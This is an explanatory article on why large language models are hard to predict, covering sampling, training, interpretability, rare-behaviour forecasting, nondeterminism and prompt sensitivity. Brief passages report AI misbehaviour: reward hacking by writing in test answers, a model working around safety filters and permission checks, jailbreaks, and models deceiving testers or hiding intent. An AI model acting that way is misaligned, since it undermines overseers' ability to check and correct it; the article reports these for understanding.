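# Why developers cannot fully predict large generative models, and how the models change through use

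## What a language model is and what its developers know about it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Language models belong to a wider class called generative models, which also includes models that produce images, video and sound. Developers train image and video generators on material such as captioned pictures. Most of the evidence about predicting generative models, and about how they change, concerns language models.

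Language models all differ from ordinary software in where their behaviour comes from. A programmer who writes a payroll program decides what it does with each kind of input, but nobody writes the rules a language model uses to answer a question about payroll tax. Developers run a training procedure over a very large body of text, which produces a very long list of numbers, and whatever rules the model follows are contained in those numbers. So developers can describe in detail how they made a model and still not know how it will answer a question nobody has asked yet.

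### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The arithmetic below uses a round figure of 100,000.

A language model consists of its weights, usually billions of numbers, and a much shorter piece of code that combines them with the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model as layers of simple processing nodes, where each weight sets the strength of one connection between nodes. The first layer receives numbers that represent the tokens, and each later layer transforms the output of the one before. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention"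 mechanism that lets the calculation for one token use information from other relevant tokens in the text.

A language model's context is all the text it receives when it computes the next token. In a chatbot, the context consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places at the start), the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached, and the latest message. Claude Opus 5, from the company Anthropic, accepts up to 1 million tokens of context, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

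Generation is a loop:

1. The software splits the context into tokens and passes them through the model.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. This is sampling.
4. The software adds that token to the end of the context and goes back to step 2, until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

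OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" as an example. "Right", "around" and "back" all fit. Suppose a model assigns them hypothetical probabilities of 70%, 15% and 10%, and spreads the remaining 5% over the rest of its vocabulary. Most draws will produce "right". If one produces "around", the model will choose every later word based on a sentence in which she turned around.

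The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a context c and an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ:

P(x₁…xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The probability of getting an exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 100-token answer had a 90% chance of being chosen, the chance of getting exactly that answer would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The model's weights don't change as it adds tokens to the text.

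### How training sets the weights

At the start of training, the model's output is close to random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program passes text through the model, looks up the probability P that the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The program tries to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log P over all the tokens. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers can forecast it with fitted formulas called scaling laws.

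*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The developers pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected high-quality text and one on long documents. For the larger model, the three stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining a general-purpose model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of such processors.

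Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Samuel Bowman points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that such a model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. Given "Write a recipe for onion soup", it may well add a second request, as if the text were a page of homework exercises.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. Developers first train the model on example answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score each response, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and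 low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but scores for tone or tact have to come from human judgements or from another model that imitates them.

An example answer shows the model what to write, while a reward signal gives it only a number. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises that number, including things its designers never had in mind. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this problem, known as reward hacking, as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a typical case in which a model that has to write a working program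 instead writes in the answers that the automated tests look for.

### What developers know exactly, and what they do not

Developers know a model's architecture, which they chose, as well as its training procedure, the sources of its data, and the exact value of every weight. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares developing a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the plant's exact shape.

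Developers use trial and error to choose even the training settings they control. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is not developed enough to work out the right settings in advance. They ran each stage several times and kept what worked. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights) side by side for 36 hours.

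Developers have only a partial understanding of the rules that the weights encode. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Nobody designed this method, and when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. Researchers can now identify many features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, but a list of features is still far from a readable set of rules.

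Even when developers publish a model's training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), researchers still need experiments to learn how training changed its behavior. Companies publish little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes the training data only by category, as public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, released every training stage, every data point and the intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changes what a model does with information it already represents. It included Olmo models because their data and the checkpoints after each post-training stage were public. This openness provided better material to study, but finding the answer still required experiments on those checkpoints, even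 though the models in the study had only 4 to 12 billion weights.

Developers also cannot be sure how a model will answer a prompt that nobody has tried. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until an input happens to call on them. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic. In a more striking case, described by Bowman, GPT-3 could do better on hard problems when a prompt asked it to write out its reasoning. The ability was already in the weights when GPT-3 was broadly released to the public, but researchers discovered it only several months later.

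Trying every prompt is impossible. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each position, the number of different prompts exactly 50 tokens long is

100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Someone who had tested a trillion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of the 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token prompts. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position, 10⁵⁰ would remain. Fifty tokens is a couple of sentences, and many real contexts are thousands of times longer.

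Engineers can predict what a program will do without testing every input if they can read and understand its code. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, but an engineer can read the routine and see what it does with all of them. A language model also has too many possible inputs to test, and its developers have no comparable code to read. They have to test a sample of prompts and infer how the model will respond to the rest, and this inference holds only as far as the model treats untested prompts like the tested ones.

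### Four things one might predict

Whether a model is predictable depends on what one is trying to predict, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things.

The exact text of a single answer is the hardest thing to predict. Someone who had the weights, the context and the random draws could in principle reproduce it, leaving aside small numerical effects in the hardware, but only by running the model, which isn't forecasting. Without the draws, nobody can expect to predict a long answer word for word.

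Predicting the spread of a model's answers to one prompt is a more modest goal than predicting each answer. Developers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and count how often it refuses, or gets the sum right. The model computes the exact probability of each possible next token, but developers have to estimate the spread of whole answers from samples. A setting called temperature makes the spread wider or narrower.

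One can also ask how often a behaviour occurs across all traffic, meaning everything that all users send. In its system card, Anthropic reports that, while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such a figure can be reliable even if no one could have predicted which completions would be involved, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. A low rate can still mean many incidents, since 0.01% of ten million completions is a thousand. The rate also depends on the users as much as on the model, because a different mix of requests would produce a different figure from the same weights.

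Before a model is trained, developers have no weights to run, so they must extrapolate its abilities from smaller models. Scaling laws forecast average loss well, but Ganguli and colleagues found that particular skills could appear abruptly.

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a developer who knows precisely how a model's answers to a thousand test prompts are distributed still doesn't know how often a given kind of answer occurs in actual use if users mostly send other kinds of prompts.

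### Four places where change can occur

"The chatbot has changed" is just as ambiguous because it can refer to a change in any of four things, which differ in who changes them and how long the change lasts.

| What changes | How it happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each message and each answer adds text | Until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | The service saves notes about a user and adds them to later contexts | Until the user or the service deletes them |
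| Surrounding service | The operator edits the system prompt, the filters or the tools, or switches models | Until the next edit |
| Weights | The developer trains the model further and releases the result | Until the developer replaces that version |

Chatting with a model does not normally change its weights. A model may behave differently at the fiftieth message than at the first because the fiftieth answer starts from a much longer text. It can also pick up a new task from a few examples within a conversation, which researchers call few-shot learning. What it picked up is in the context, so a new conversation starts without it unless the service has stored a note.

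Confusion on this point is common because ChatGPT does improve through further training on users' conversations, unless they opt out, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. That training is a separate step, which produces new weights for a later release. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists separate settings for memory and model improvement. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2024 that people who imagine a model remembering and training on everything they type find it hard to believe a company that says it has switched this off. Conversations don't change a model whose weights are fixed, although the company may still keep a log of the prompts.

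One set of weights can behave differently depending on the service built around it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable is on general release and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users and gives it looser safeguards. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests without any retraining. One product name can also cover more than one set of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes.

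In April 2025 ChatGPT users went through several of these changes in less than a week, while the model name on their screens stayed the same. OpenAI released a newly trained version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April, and it turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday the 27th the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about a day.

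## Three views of how predictable these models can become

Researchers disagree about how much of this uncertainty will last. In what might be called the complexity view, any system of this kind will produce surprises, however carefully people study it. In the interpretability view, the surprises come because developers can't yet read the rules that training has stored in the weights, but they could learn to. In the more practical forecasting view, developers can predict how often a model will misbehave without knowing why.

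People at Anthropic have argued for all three views. Amodei, the best-known advocate of reading models' internals, also co-wrote the 2022 paper with Ganguli and others that sets out much of the case that models will keep surprising their developers.

### Surprise as a property of the system

Ganguli and colleagues try to explain how average loss can fall smoothly as models grow while particular skills appear suddenly. They point out that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model can write. If three-digit sums made up one token in a million, a model could go from failing almost all of them to solving most, and its average loss would change by only a few millionths. They compare this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than the seasonal average does. The comparison shows that sudden jumps are compatible with a smooth average, but developers can't use it to predict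 when a jump will come, which Ganguli and colleagues concede is unclear.

In their account, surprises come from untried prompts as well as from model size, and the range of possible behaviour widens further if customers train the model on their own data. Answers are also open-ended, so even when the model, topic and task are fixed, it is hard to know in advance whether an answer will be helpful or harmful. On this account, the problem gets worse as models grow, because larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones.

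Bowman argues that scaling laws give a company good reason to expect that a bigger model will be worth having, so it can commit millions of dollars in advance. But the company can't use them to predict which skills the model will have or what precautions those skills will require. He calls this "buying a mystery box". Writing in 2023, Bowman also doubted that examining a model's internal workings would help much. He thought any precise explanation of a model's behaviour was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand" because a model has hundreds of billions of connections.

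*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) gives the fullest theory of this view. In the paper, a complex system is one with many interacting parts, whose behavior as a whole is hard to predict from those parts. The ocean is an example, since chemists understand a single water molecule well, but that knowledge is far from enough to explain waves. Similarly, anyone can compute exactly what a single node (an artificial neuron) in a model will do with any input and still have no idea what the whole model will do.

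A model's abilities may have little to do with its designers' intentions. A program that summarises news has to copy names it has never seen before, so engineers once built a special copying mechanism into a summarising model. The transformer's designers wanted a network that would run efficiently on parallel hardware, and transformers turned out to copy anyway. Conversely, engineers have designed several models to use very long texts, but those models often ignore the distant parts.

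Standard tests, known as benchmarks, don't solve the problem, because somebody has to think of a behaviour before testing for it. Researchers discovered by looking at its output that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would summarise an article if they typed "TL;DR" after it. Holtzman and colleagues find it hard to imagine a benchmark that would have revealed this. They also don't think that publishing every company's weights would be enough. That wouldn't explain how ChatGPT can write a short story, partly because nobody can yet explain how anything, including a person, writes one.

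Their remedy is a catalogue of behaviours. They define a behaviour as a rule that takes a prompt and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. The value of a rule is the amount of uncertainty it removes, measured in bits:

I(output; rule) = H(output) − H(output | rule)

H(output) is the uncertainty before using the rule, and H(output | rule) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of all conversations, so the uncertainty about agreement is 1 bit. A rule sorts the conversations into two equal groups, and the model agrees in 90% of one and 10% of the other. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the rule removes 0.53 bits. If 95% of conversations were in the group with 90% agreement, the same rule would remove only 0.12 bits, because always guessing "agrees" would already be right most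 of the time.

Holtzman and colleagues also want rules to be short, because a complete copy of a model, run without random draws, would predict the original perfectly but would not explain anything about it.

The complexity view still allows for some prediction. Holtzman and colleagues think that models are far easier to study than brains, because researchers can rerun the same model from the same starting point, store every result, and measure the model without disturbing it. People also forecast waves from records of waves and wind, without tracking the molecules.

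### Ignorance that better tools could cure

Amodei made the best-known case for the interpretability view in April 2025. He argues that many of the dangers of AI arise because nobody can see what a model is doing. Developers can't meaningfully predict whether a model will deceive people, so they struggle to rule deception out, and they can't find firm evidence of it either. Models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers have tried to prevent. From the outside, developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it. Amodei hopes that if they could look inside the model, they might block jailbreaks systematically.

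Amodei also argues against relying on testing alone. Testing works worst on deceit, since a deceitful model may give the answers its testers want. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The reply may carry some information, but nobody would rely on it.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses against jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. This aim is more modest than predicting every answer, and he speaks of setting bounds on a model's possible errors. He bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. When he wrote, researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized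 model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

This view has some historical support. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) notes that people ran steam engines for a long time before anyone understood how they worked, and that the effort to understand them produced thermodynamics. This is a good precedent for coming to understand a technology already in use, but perhaps not for understanding what every neuron does, because thermodynamics describes a gas by a few bulk quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and doesn't follow each molecule.

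Interpretability researchers disagree about how much their field can achieve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and now looked for partial understanding that helps with a particular safety problem. The team couldn't rule out complete reverse-engineering, but thought it was far out of reach. One commenter on the post complained that the field seemed to have given up on deep scientific progress. Another, a long-standing sceptic of reverse-engineering, thanked the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for announcing the change openly and wrote that the outcome had been foreseeable.

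By September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers had given up looking for one master technique, taken up many smaller ones, and begun to find the work exciting again.

In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large language models have one main job, and that understanding some of them makes the rest easier to understand, as in a crossword. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make single neurons unreadable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's argument at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for working with neurons directly.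 In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the features that researchers extract with separate tools.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda as saying that the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his more basic doubt that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if they can make sense of some of it. A neuron that detects pointed objects, for example, might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. This is a small-scale version of the complexity view, which holds that knowing the parts isn't enough to know how they interact.

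Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in an October 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo funciona*. He doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside these networks, and preferred to look for ways to break an AI's route to an answer into steps that people can follow.

### Forecasts that need no explanation

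Advocates of the forecasting view think that developers can predict how models will behave without a theory of how they work, much as motor insurers set premiums without a theory of human attention.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 99.9% chance of missing it, though users would run into it every day. Developers can therefore learn little about rare behaviour from a clean test result.

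Jones and colleagues get around this by estimating the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer. A query that receives a safe answer in testing may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of receiving a harmful one. They measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the sample of queries grows, then extend the trend to much larger samples. They rely on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. The theory describes the extreme values of a distribution under fairly general conditions, whatever process produced them, so forecasters can use it without knowing how the model works internally.

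OpenAI researchers have applied the same attitude to more common failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model and have an unreleased model write the next reply. If the conversations are a fair sample of what people will ask, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the share after release. Nobody has to guess which prompts will cause trouble, because a large enough sample already contains most of them. The company can measure the error in this "checkable forecast", as Williams and colleagues call it, by repeating the count on live traffic after release.

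The strongest point in this view's favour may be that anyone with the data can check how accurate a predicted rate is. Claims to understand a model are hard to check, and DeepMind's interpretability team admits that it spent much of 2024 improving measures whose meaning was unclear.

The insurance comparison is imperfect, however, because a motor insurer can count on its customers to make mistakes more or less independently, while all users of a chatbot use the same model weights. A flaw that no sample has caught may therefore affect a great many users at once. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

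### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks who is predicting what, and when. Bowman's mystery box describes the position of a company that hasn't trained its model yet. Amodei's scan examines a model that already exists, and the forecasts by Williams and colleagues cover all the traffic such a model will receive. Without contradiction, a company could be unable to say which skills its next model will have, find an unwelcome tendency by examining the finished model, and then estimate how often users will encounter it.

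The views also differ on which inputs to count, which affects the value of a rule in the formula from Holtzman and colleagues. Researchers who want to reverse-engineer a model completely need rules that hold for every possible input, including long strings of gibberish. Forecasters weight inputs by how often people send them. They may be right about next month's traffic without knowing how the model would respond to a prompt that nobody has sent, and this gap does no harm unless someone sends that prompt.

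Amodei accepts much of the complexity view. In a footnote, he groups AI models with economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Unlike Bowman, he thinks researchers can recover enough of the detail to be useful. Holtzman and colleagues want their catalogue of behaviours to guide work on the internals, and they give an example of this happening. Researchers first noticed that transformers copy, then found the components that do the copying. That led them to related components, called induction heads, which seem to let a model pick up a pattern from examples in its context.

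Forecasters may also need help from interpretability. To count deceptive replies, someone has to recognise them, and Williams and colleagues say that this often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. They warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If that happens, a forecaster who cannot see the model's internals could produce a precise count that misses deceptive replies.

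### Where they part

Five disagreements remain even when everyone agrees on what they are trying to predict.

1. Do new abilities appear without warning? If smaller models give no sign of what a larger one will do, Bowman's mystery box stays shut until someone has paid for the training. If finer measurements show an ability building up gradually, developers can prepare for it. Replaying old conversations won't help much here, since people seldom keep asking a model for things it can't do.

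2. Can developers foresee the effects of training? Amodei's cycle of scanning and treatment works only if the treatment does roughly what the developer intends. Bowman warned that more capable models can better recognise the circumstances of their training, and so may learn to behave as expected there and unexpectedly elsewhere. In that case every new round of post-training could bring surprises of its own.

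3. Does knowing the internals improve forecasts? Explaining an answer after the event isn't enough. A fair test would compare someone who can read a model's features with someone who has seen only its past outputs, and ask which of them better predicts its response to new prompts. DeepMind's team had expected detectors built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and by and large they didn't.

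4. Does past traffic represent future traffic? Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why they might not, including new applications, new tools, world events and seasonal habits. A more capable model may also attract different requests. They caution that their results don't show that forecasts would survive a sudden change in what models are able to do.

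5. Does a model hold still long enough for a forecast to stay valid? Holtzman and colleagues were already complaining in 2023 that commercial models changed from day to day. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A scan of the weights would survive an edit to the system prompt, but a forecast of how the service behaves might not. Both would need redoing once the company released new weights.

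## Why the same question can get different answers

Two people who send a chatbot the same question at the same moment will usually get different answers, even though both are using the same weights. Most of the variation comes from the random draw that developers deliberately use to pick each token. A smaller part comes from rounding in the servers' arithmetic, which remains even with the random draw turned off. People also rarely ask a question in exactly the same words, and rewording a question without changing its meaning often affects whether the answer is right more than repeating the question does.

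### How temperature changes the draw

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which developers can adjust through a number called the temperature, T. For a token i with score zᵢ,

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose someone asks whether a ten-year-old washing machine is worth repairing, and the only plausible first words are "Yes", with a score of 2.0, and "No", with 1.5. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.5) about 4.48, so "Yes" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%, and "No" has 38%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both scores, which widens the gap between them and changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. At temperature 2, they are 56% and 44%. Division by zero is undefined,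 so the software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token.

When a customer asks whether a machine is worth repairing, the model chooses each word of its answer partly at random. If it starts with "No", it will probably go on to explain why a new machine is better value. Another customer who asks the same question might get "Yes" and reasons to call a repairer. A long answer contains many points where a different choice could change what follows.

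Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. In an example from Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a setting called top-p is 0.5, the software draws only from A and B, because their probabilities already add up to 0.5.

Answers in different words can still have much the same content. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, at temperature 1. They scored how close the answers were in meaning from 0 to 1, and both models averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. However, two answers about the same virus share most of their subject matter, so they could probably score well and still contradict each other on a detail.

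### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, when the model picks no words at random. In September 2025 Horace He, a researcher at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits, in a format called floating point, and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

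A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores that work at once. The GPU programs that compute a model's next token combine the partial sums in a fixed order, so the total doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Horace He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, although the chip was working in parallel and rounding throughout. Many engineers blame parallel processing for changes in the order of addition, but that explanation applies only to some other GPU programs.

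Providers process many users' requests together in a batch because GPUs are most efficient that way, and the size of the batch varies. With a large batch, the software can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then combines the subtotals. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, so the last digits of the results can differ. The server would produce exactly the same results if it received the same set of simultaneous requests again, but each user controls only one request in that set and can't see how busy the server is.

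A change in the last digits of the scores usually makes no difference, because one token scores well above the rest. But suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0001 and 2.0000. At temperature 1, they are almost equally likely to be chosen, and they remain so if rounding reverses their order. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the higher score, so the same reversal changes which token it picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

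Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. From the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 8 responses account for at most 8 of the distinct answers, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions at later points where two or more tokens were nearly tied.

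To fix the problem, He rewrote three kinds of operation so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix makes the software slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after one improvement. The company had not tried very hard to optimise it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which generates text, verifies it and goes back where necessary. It adds overhead mainly to the requests that need exact repeats.

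Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or another version of the software. But these numerical effects seem to affect whether an answer is repeated exactly more than they affect its quality. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran four model configurations at temperature zero on several thousand versions of school maths problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results switched between right and wrong, about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

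### What the major services promise

Above temperature zero, a customer who wants exact repeats also has to control the random draws. Some services accept a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and so determines every draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not remove variation in the server's arithmetic.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't promise identical output. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only "mostly deterministic" results. According to the software vendor Future AGI, OpenAI has since deprecated the seed, and its newer developer interface doesn't have one. GPT-6 models accept a temperature setting only if the customer turns their reasoning off. In a September 2025 version of its documentation, Google Cloud promises a best effort and adds that "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed."

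Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, and its documentation doesn't claim that runs are repeatable, according to tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint Not a Contract* (2026). The post warns engineers against tests that require identical text from Claude at temperature zero. Cohere, a smaller developer, promises that the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, but warns that later model updates may break this. Customers who need exact repeats are better off running an open-weight model on their own machines with He's fix.

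### When only the wording changes

These measures help only if someone sends exactly the same text again. Faghih and colleagues studied what happens when the same question is worded differently. They used a language model to reword the questions in six benchmarks and kept the versions that automatic judges accepted as equivalent. Human annotators agreed with the judges on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. Between 18 and 21 models, many of them small, then answered every version.

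On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the typical model answered 55% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The figure was 37% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and between 20% and 24% for two maths tests and a test of using software tools. Chance variation between runs explains only part of this. In a smaller experiment at temperature 0.7, one Qwen3 model's answers to TruthfulQA questions switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of comparisons with the same wording and 17.2% with different wording. Answers switched more often when the wording changed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

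An average score can't show how dependable a model is. Let A be the probability that a model answers a question correctly in a randomly chosen wording. The chance of getting it right in all of k wordings is Aᵏ, and the chance of getting it right in at least one is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in every wording and always fails the rest has the same average as a model with an 80% chance on every question. Over five wordings, the first model gets all five right for 80% of the questions, but the second does so for only 0.8⁵, or 33%. The second model does, however, get almost every question right at least once. It would suit a programmer who can test each answer and try again, while the first would be better for a company that feeds answers straight into other software. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages and found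 that, in about half of the pairs, the better model depended on which of these two measures they used.

Larger and newer models are also sensitive to wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and worded the request in several ways. The table gives the share of answers with the right length.

| Wording | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, reasoning off |
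|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 80.7% | 58.3% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 35.7% | 56.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 83.0% | 42.0% |

Each percentage comes from 300 answers, so chance can't explain a drop of 45 points. Putting the number at the end of the sentence more than halved Claude's success rate but barely changed GPT-5.5's. The "avoid" wording lowered GPT-5.5's success rate but not Claude's. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have been wrong about which phrasing to avoid with the other.

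Even within one model, there may be no wording that works best for every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis covering four models, found that the specific combination of wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions. A phrasing that worked well on one question could fail on another.

Typing errors can also change a model's answers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter in a tenth of the words with a letter from a neighbouring key. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning turned on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. In the smaller models they studied most closely, adding fillers such as "um" did almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a misspelt word splits into unusual tokens, whereas an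 "um" leaves the tokens of the other words intact.

The layout of a prompt can affect a model's answers a great deal or hardly at all. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. But *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that, for four of five recent models, there was no consistent difference between instructions in plain text and instructions in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists.

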